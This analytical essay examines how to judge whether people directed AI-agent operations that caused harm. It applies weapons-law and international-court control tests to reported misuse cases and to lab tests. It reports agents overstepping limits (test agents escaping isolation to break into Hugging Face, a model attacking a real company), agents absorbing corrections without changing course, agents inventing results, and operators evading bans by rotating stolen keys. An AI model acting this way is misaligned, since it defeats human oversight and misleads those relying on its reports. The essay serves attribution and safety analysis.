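Of the weapons criteria on limits, the rule that a system must not change its own parameters best marks where human direction ends. A judge compares the limits a person authorised with those the agent followed and looks for the first material difference that no human decision explains. This test works for software as well as drones, and for crimes as well as lawful attacks. But the comparison is impossible if the operator set no limits, and an agent told to make as much money as it can has almost none. The judge then has to rely on who chose the victims and what the operator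 approved.

### Corrections and stop orders

To redirect an agent, a person must change what it does, not just get it to acknowledge a correction. Sahoo uses the term "correction absorption" for when an agent formally accepts an order but carries on much as before. To measure this, Sahoo proposes dividing the change in behaviour that followed the order by the change the commander intended. In Sahoo's invented mission, a commander tells drones to disregard a false target, and one drone moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for a moderate correction and 0.9 for a large one. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but an investigator can make a rough version of the comparison by checking how the agent's commands changed after the correction, rather than relying on its reply.

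A stop order also has to arrive before the harm is done. Finland told the Geneva talks that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a person may have only seconds to intervene. If an agent makes five requests a second and its operator takes two minutes to notice a problem and another minute to respond, the agent will have made 900 requests in that time. Most of a large database may still be uncopied by then, but an agent sending ransom demands may already have sent them all.

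The order must also reach every copy. In GTG-10007's operation, a lead agent divided work among many subagents, while thirteen other agents collected material on a schedule. Stopping the lead agent might have left its subagents running, and the schedule might have restarted the collectors after they were stopped. Some effects continue when no agent is running. For example, GTG-50029 tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would infect the system again.

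The ICRC stressed in Geneva that the measures on limiting and deactivating weapons require users to be *able* to do these things, not to do them every time. An army can test a stop mechanism and record the result, but a criminal's ability to stop an agent is harder to establish. If the operator once ordered a pause and all the agents stopped within seconds, the operator had that ability. An operator who never wants to stop the agents leaves no such evidence, and the logs may look the same as those of an operator who could not have stopped them.

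There may be indirect evidence that the operator could stop the operation, such as a script for ending every job, access to the servers or a successful stop in an earlier campaign. A stop condition written in advance is better evidence. Finland observed that an autonomous weapon's own systems can abort an attack after direct human control is no longer possible. Likewise, an instruction to halt on reaching a hospital's network shows that the operator set a limit, even if the agent never reached one.

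Proof that the operator could have stopped the agent shows that the operator had power over the operation, but not who chose what the agent did while it ran.

### The developer's switch

The company that supplies the model may also be able to interrupt an operation. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and with GTG-10007. The December weapons draft did not specify who must be able to deactivate a weapon, so a literal reader could count an AI company's ability to close an account as human control over the operation. Belgium's objection to approval by a manufacturer applies here. The company could cut off access to the model, but it did not choose the goal or the victims, and it did not know there was anything to stop until it detected the activity.

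That power is incomplete. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50029 rotated stolen keys so that its traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners, which meant a company could not end the campaign by closing one account. An operator may also switch to another company's model, or download one and run it on a private computer, where its developer cannot shut it off.

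Someone who responds to a ban by opening a new account and entering the same instructions has decided again to continue the operation. A change of access key is weaker evidence of such a decision, since GTG-50020's operation switched keys automatically.

A company that knows about an operation and could stop it also makes a decision when it lets the operation continue. The company may then be partly responsible for the later harm, but that does not mean it chose the victims.

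## Reaching a verdict when the human wants the harm

An investigator reaches a verdict by combining findings on who chose the victims, what the operator knew at each approval, and what the operator could limit or stop. How to combine them depends on what the verdict is for.

### What the verdict is for

An AI developer that discovers an agent inside a stranger's network has to determine whether a person sent it there. If so, the incident is misuse. If the agent went there by itself, the incident is autonomous behaviour, and the developer should look for a fault in its own system. The classification usually depends on who chose the victim, which is why GTG-1002's espionage counts as misuse and the break-in by OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face does not. One operation can contain both misuse and autonomous behaviour, because a criminal's agent may rob the firm it was told to rob and then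 move on to a firm that nobody mentioned.

A developer choosing a safeguard needs to know which decision led to the harm. Banning accounts and training models to recognise cover stories work against people who direct agents to do harm, while tighter confinement works against agents that depart from their instructions. Some remedies for one problem worsen the other, since an agent that follows its user more faithfully departs from instructions less often but is also more useful to a thief.

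Naming a responsible person takes the most evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal about states' cyber operations, separates three levels of attribution: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another. Criminal cases have the same gaps. Logs may prove that whoever held a stolen access key ordered a theft, without showing who held the key. That evidence is enough for a developer to classify the incident as misuse, but not for a prosecutor to charge anyone.

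The standard of proof should vary too. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia because the charge was grave. A company deciding whether to suspend an account can act on much weaker evidence.

### Why the incentives run backwards

In the weapons debate, a lack of human control counts against whoever used the weapon, so lawful forces want to show that they had control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes treaty language that would strengthen this incentive and lead governments to keep every log showing they were in charge. A state would be responsible for the damage its autonomous cyber weapon did, even if no human picked the individual targets. To escape liability, it would have to show that the system had scored above a set threshold for human control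 at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

A criminal has the opposite incentive, to hide evidence of control, because it could identify them. Some businesses sell that concealment. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that changed its political line to suit whoever was paying, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. If an investigator finds no instructions from a client in such a case, they cannot conclude that the agency chose its own politics.

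Extortionists may exaggerate their control to victims and deny it in court. According to Anthropic, intruders at one energy company claimed they could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anyone seeking a ransom has a reason to claim this, true or not. Records that operators kept for their own use, such as target lists and notes to colleagues, deserve more weight than their boasts or denials.

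Lacking control over an operation also does not excuse starting it. Someone who tells an agent to rob anybody it can has made a harmful decision before the agent finds its first victim. The law of war treats people who lay mines similarly. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) discusses the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Laying a mine can count as direct participation, even though chance affects whom it harms and the person who laid it may be far away when it explodes.

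Saito and colleagues argue that the rule on direct participation in hostilities fails for a hacktivist who configures a team of AI agents, gives them a broad goal and leaves. Under ICRC guidance, a person participates directly only if the harm follows from their act in one causal step, or if the act is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation. Neither condition is met, because the agents make the important decisions after the launch and no other people take part. The hacktivist therefore counts as an indirect participant, like a weapons manufacturer, which Saito and colleagues consider contrary to the rule's purpose. But the rule only determines whom an army may attack, so being an indirect participant does not make the hacktivist innocent.

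### What a criminal operation lacks

Article 36 included a framework of accountability among its elements of control, and the diplomats' draft added a chain of command and training. States also review the legality of new weapons, but a lone fraudster operates without any of these.

Some harmful operations have an internal hierarchy. Anthropic describes a Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation scored employees' articles and had a three-strike dismissal process. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator kept it under neutral labels. Staff were accountable to their employer for their loyalty, but this did not protect listeners from false stories. An investigator could use the contracts as evidence of who was in charge without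 treating them as the accountability that Article 36 had in mind.

A judge who kept accountability in the test would find criminals less in control simply because they had avoided scrutiny. For example, the scoring system of Nayak and colleagues gives a tenth of the total weight to whether anyone can audit the operation afterwards, and this part scores zero if no log of individual actions survives. It also assigns the lowest score where public reports don't cover some part of the system. These rules are reasonable for a government with a duty to keep records, but a thief could lower the score by deleting the logs.

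Accountability is therefore better left out of the test of who directed the operation. The verdict is supposed to help somebody hold the operator to account, so it can't depend on whether a system for doing that already existed.

### An agent that obeys perfectly

Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to trick pensioners out of their savings. The agent follows every instruction, reports honestly and stops when told. The fraudster understands how the agent works and accepts the result, so the outcome traces to a human. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so whether the agent meets it depends on whose reasons count.

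The agent tracks the relevant reasons perfectly if only the fraudster's matter. It fails if the pensioners' reasons matter too, because it would carry on however much they needed the money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed that a system under full control could pursue bad goals, so they don't have to accept the second reading. *Human-controllable AI* comes much closer to accepting it, because it expects meaningful human control to keep a system in line with human values, ethical principles and social norms.

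On that broader definition, the agent is not under meaningful human control, even though a human directs the fraud completely. An agent can also briefly be under meaningful human control while not following its operator's direction. In the Central African operation, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security action against them. Claude refused, which fitted those people's interests better than it fitted the operator's wishes. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources, and so still directed the campaign.

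The scores in Nayak and colleagues suggest that an operation can fall short of acceptable human control even when someone directed it. Their threshold for acceptable control rises with the likelihood that a target is civilian, reaching 0.98 out of 1 for wholly civilian targets. None of the 11 state-attributed operations they scored reached that level, and neither did an imaginary well-governed system, at 0.91. Volt Typhoon, a campaign that kept access to critical American infrastructure for at least five years, scored 0.66. The weights and thresholds are illustrative, but few people would take that score to mean that nobody directed Volt Typhoon. Fraud victims are civilians too, so practically every fraud would fail the same test, and that result would not help anyone find out who ran the fraud.

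A verdict on misuse will be clearer if it states whether a person *directed* a particular act and reserves "meaningful human control" for judging whether a use of AI was acceptable.

### Effective control and overall control

The International Court of Justice has faced a related problem when a state backs an armed group. In the 1980s the United States largely financed, trained, equipped and organised the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings. In 1986 the court held that even a decisive American role in financing the group, selecting its targets and planning the whole of its operation would not be enough to make the United States responsible. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 2007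 the court confirmed that a state must have this control over each operation in question, and found no proof that Serbia had such control over the Srebrenica massacre.

In its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, rejected such a strict standard. It required only "overall control" for organised armed groups. The state must help plan or coordinate the group's military activity, as well as equip and finance it, but need not choose targets or order specific acts. The tribunal reasoned that states could otherwise use a lack of specific instructions as an excuse to avoid responsibility. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) defended overall control for such groups after the ICJ had declined to apply it.

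These tests can lead to different verdicts on the same AI-run operation. Suppose a criminal breaks into a software supplier, plans the theft of its customers' data, personally picks 12 customers and leaves the AI agents to pick another 188. The criminal is responsible for all 200 thefts under the overall control test, because they organised and planned the whole operation. Under the effective control test, they are responsible only for the 12, unless there is further evidence that they directed the other 188.

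The ICTY might not apply its overall control test to AI agents. It reserved the test for groups with a structure and a chain of command, because their members normally follow the group's standards and obey its head. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. The Chinese-speaking espionage group GTG-10007 had a lead agent that gave work to subagents, which looks like a hierarchy but does not prove obedience. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to their owners.

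Both tests also link one person or group to another, whereas an AI agent is software. Nayak and colleagues point out that when a state's own organ uses an autonomous system, the state is responsible, and no one has to show that it controlled the particular action. A criminal court might similarly treat an AI agent's acts as the user's own. The two tests would apply more naturally to a government that hires an influence firm, whatever software the firm uses.

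The rulings on state responsibility are still useful comparisons. The 1986 ruling does not necessarily conflict with treating the choice of victim as strong evidence of direction, because the contras' alleged crimes included murder and torture, which do not follow from selecting a military target. An operator who orders an agent to steal a named company's data specifies the wrong as well as the victim, which is closer to the specific instructions that both courts accept as grounds for responsibility. If the agent then blackmails the company's staff without being told to, the blackmail is more like the contras' crimes.

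The ICJ also distinguished the potential to control a group from actual control. The contras' dependence on American aid gave the United States leverage, but the court lacked evidence that it had used this leverage to direct their strategy and tactics. The ability to switch off an agent gives its operator similar leverage.

The cases also show that a party can be responsible without having directed the harm. The United States remained responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua. Serbia violated its duty to prevent genocide because it had the means to try and manifestly did not use them. The ICTY gave the example of a state that asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat. If the detective mistreats the diplomat, the state is responsible because it assigned the task. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be responsible for what its test agents did to Hugging Face, even though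 none of its staff chose that target.

### The recorded cases compared

The table applies the three checks to eight recorded operations. "None reported" means that the developer's published account mentions none.

| Case | Unit | Targets | Approvals | Limits | Departure from human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Each of at least 17 organisations | The agent's scans found them and the operator wrote the ranking scheme; the final choice is unclear | None reported | Saved instructions on methods | None reported |
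| State espionage (GTG-1002) | Each of roughly 30 organisations | People named them | Perhaps four to six per campaign, after minutes of review | The agent waited at each gate | None reported, though the agent invented some results |
| Russian-linked espionage (GTG-20006) | Each organisation or person directly attacked | People chose the organisations; hotel guests became targets by connecting | People revised workflows; no gates reported | Some jobs and repairs ran unattended | None reported |
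| 34-hour credential theft (GTG-50014) | Each corporate client of the software supplier | No record of who selected the clients | None reported | A general goal | Impossible to tell without a stated limit |
| Chinese-speaking espionage (GTG-10007) | Each organisation scanned or entered | People set the sectors; each sweep added targets | None reported for scans; people took part in break-ins | No cap reported on scans | None reported; the design allowed the list to grow |
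| Fake dating apps (GTG-15001) | Each deceived user | Whoever joined | None for most messages | Fixed stages and a ban on admitting automation | None reported |
| OpenAI's test | Each outside system entered | The agents chose them | None from a person | Isolation, which the agents got round | Yes |
| Anthropic's test with an invented company | The real company attacked | People named a fictional company and the model attacked a real one | None reported | None on where the model could look | Yes; it carried on after recognising a real system |

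The approvals column alone is a poor guide to the verdict. The dating-app studio approved few individual messages, but it designed the deception and wrote the rules the AI personas followed, so it clearly directed the fraud. In the two test cases, the human clearly did not direct the operation, at least in the choice of victim. The credential theft remains undecided until someone can establish who selected the clients.

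### One verdict in full

The GTG-1002 case has enough detail for a complete verdict. Suppose a developer wants to classify the theft of a database from one company that the group attacked. The unit of analysis is that company, so events at the other targets are only background.

People named the company before the agent began, which is strong evidence that they chose the victim. Nothing suggests that the agent attacked a different organisation by mistake.

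A person then reviewed a report on a specific weakness and approved the break-in. The operators could probably follow the report and had enough time for such a narrow decision. Their approval of taking the data is weaker evidence, because the agent had already ranked the records.

The agent stopped at the gates, so the group could in practice limit the operation between stages. No public evidence shows how quickly the group could have stopped it within a stage. Anthropic reports no change of goal or victim.

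The verdict is that people directed the break-in and the theft, while the agent chose most of the methods and influenced which records they took. The evidence is strong on the choice of victim, reasonably good on the approval of the break-in and weak on the selection of data. The developer should classify the incident as misuse.

Later evidence from the logs that a script had given the approvals would weaken the finding about the separate stages. It would not change the verdict, because people would still have named the company and set the plan in motion.

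Suppose instead that the humans gave their approvals, but the server belonged to a hospital and the agent had wrongly reported that it belonged to the named company. The unit is still the organisation whose database the group copied, but the verdict on who chose that victim is reversed. Nobody chose the hospital, because the person who approved the break-in relied on the agent's false report. People directed an attack on the company, and the agent's mistake turned it into an attack on the hospital.

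The group is still responsible, since it ordered a crime and ran the agent that committed it. But the developer now has an agent error to address as well as misuse. Closing the group's accounts would deal with the misuse. To make similar mistakes less likely elsewhere, including in lawful security tests, the developer would also need to improve how its agents check who owns a system.

### Common errors

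A judge can get all the facts right and still reach the wrong verdict in several ways:

- **Treating any gate as control.** A gate shows only that the agent waited for a signal. Another agent may give that signal, as in OpenAI's test, or a person who does not know what comes next.
- **Treating the absence of gates as the absence of direction.** In one workflow run by the extortion group GTG-50020, agents attacked web applications without supervision. But the operator had deployed them against a target's applications and run the software with exploitation switched on. Much of the direction came before the agents started.
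- **Treating a silent record as proof that nobody decided.** The reused templates in the Central African case suggested to Anthropic that most of the planning happened before anyone wrote a prompt.
- **Treating later approval as an earlier choice.** An operator who welcomes data from an unexpected victim may become responsible for keeping or selling it. The ICTY even accepted a state's public endorsement of an unlawful act as grounds for attributing that act to the state. But the endorsement does not change who picked the victim.

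### The case against using weapons criteria

A critic could accept every finding about GTG-1002 and still object to borrowing these criteria. Article 36 and the diplomats wanted to restrain lawful forces, and much of what they asked for makes no sense when applied to a criminal. Criminal courts already have concepts of intention, recklessness and complicity, which judges have refined over many cases. The hacktivist example in Saito and colleagues shows that a rule designed for war can misclassify somebody who launches a harmful operation and walks away.

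This objection is right about guilt, which a criminal court should decide under criminal law. If a verdict served only to name a culprit, the weapons criteria would add little beyond a list of facts to look for. But a developer can't learn from a conviction whether its model exceeded its instructions, or whether a better approval screen would have prevented the harm. Criminal law is also an awkward way to classify the test incidents, in which nobody intended a crime.

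Once a judge removes accountability and the duty of care from the standard, only the parts about targets, information, limits and intervention remain. These are useful, but they are no longer the standard that Article 36 proposed, and a verdict of "meaningful human control" would imply a moral approval that nobody intends.

### Yes, no or a matter of degree

Article 36's elements allow for degrees of control. This suits AI-run operations because an operator may choose the victim carefully but know almost nothing about the method, and a yes-or-no answer would hide that difference.

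Nayak and colleagues measure meaningful human control as a weighted sum of five scores, each from 0 to 1: the user's understanding of the system (weighted 0.25), ability to predict its actions (0.25), ability to override it (0.30), time to intervene (0.10) and ability to audit it afterwards (0.10). The total makes cases easy to compare, but it can hide the most important fact about a case.

Two imaginary operators both score 0.60, although one chose all the victims and the other chose none. The first understands the agent fully, names every victim in advance and keeps complete records, but has no way to stop it and no time to intervene. This operator gets full marks for understanding, prediction and audit and zero for the rest. The second understands the agent fairly well (0.8), can stop it at any moment and has hours to do so, but keeps no records and has no idea whom it will attack.

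Nayak and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. A system that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else totals 0.88. That total is just above their threshold of 0.875 for a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, even though the override score is far below what they require. They therefore check each part separately as well as the total.

Saito and colleagues propose a narrower measure, a five-level scale of how much of the important decision-making the human fixed when launching the system. This fits the question of direction better because the score does not depend on how well records were kept. But it focuses on the launch, so a judge would still have to add any later corrections or approvals. They also found that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not record this information, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from instructions and logs.

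Some decisions still have to be yes or no, such as whether a developer closes an account or a court convicts a suspect. Whoever assesses the operation can report separately how much the human directed it through the choice of victim, the approvals and the limits, and how strong the evidence is for each. Whoever has to act can then set a threshold that suits the action. Strong evidence that somebody named the victim might be enough to close an account, but a court would not convict a particular suspect until investigators had also shown who typed the name.
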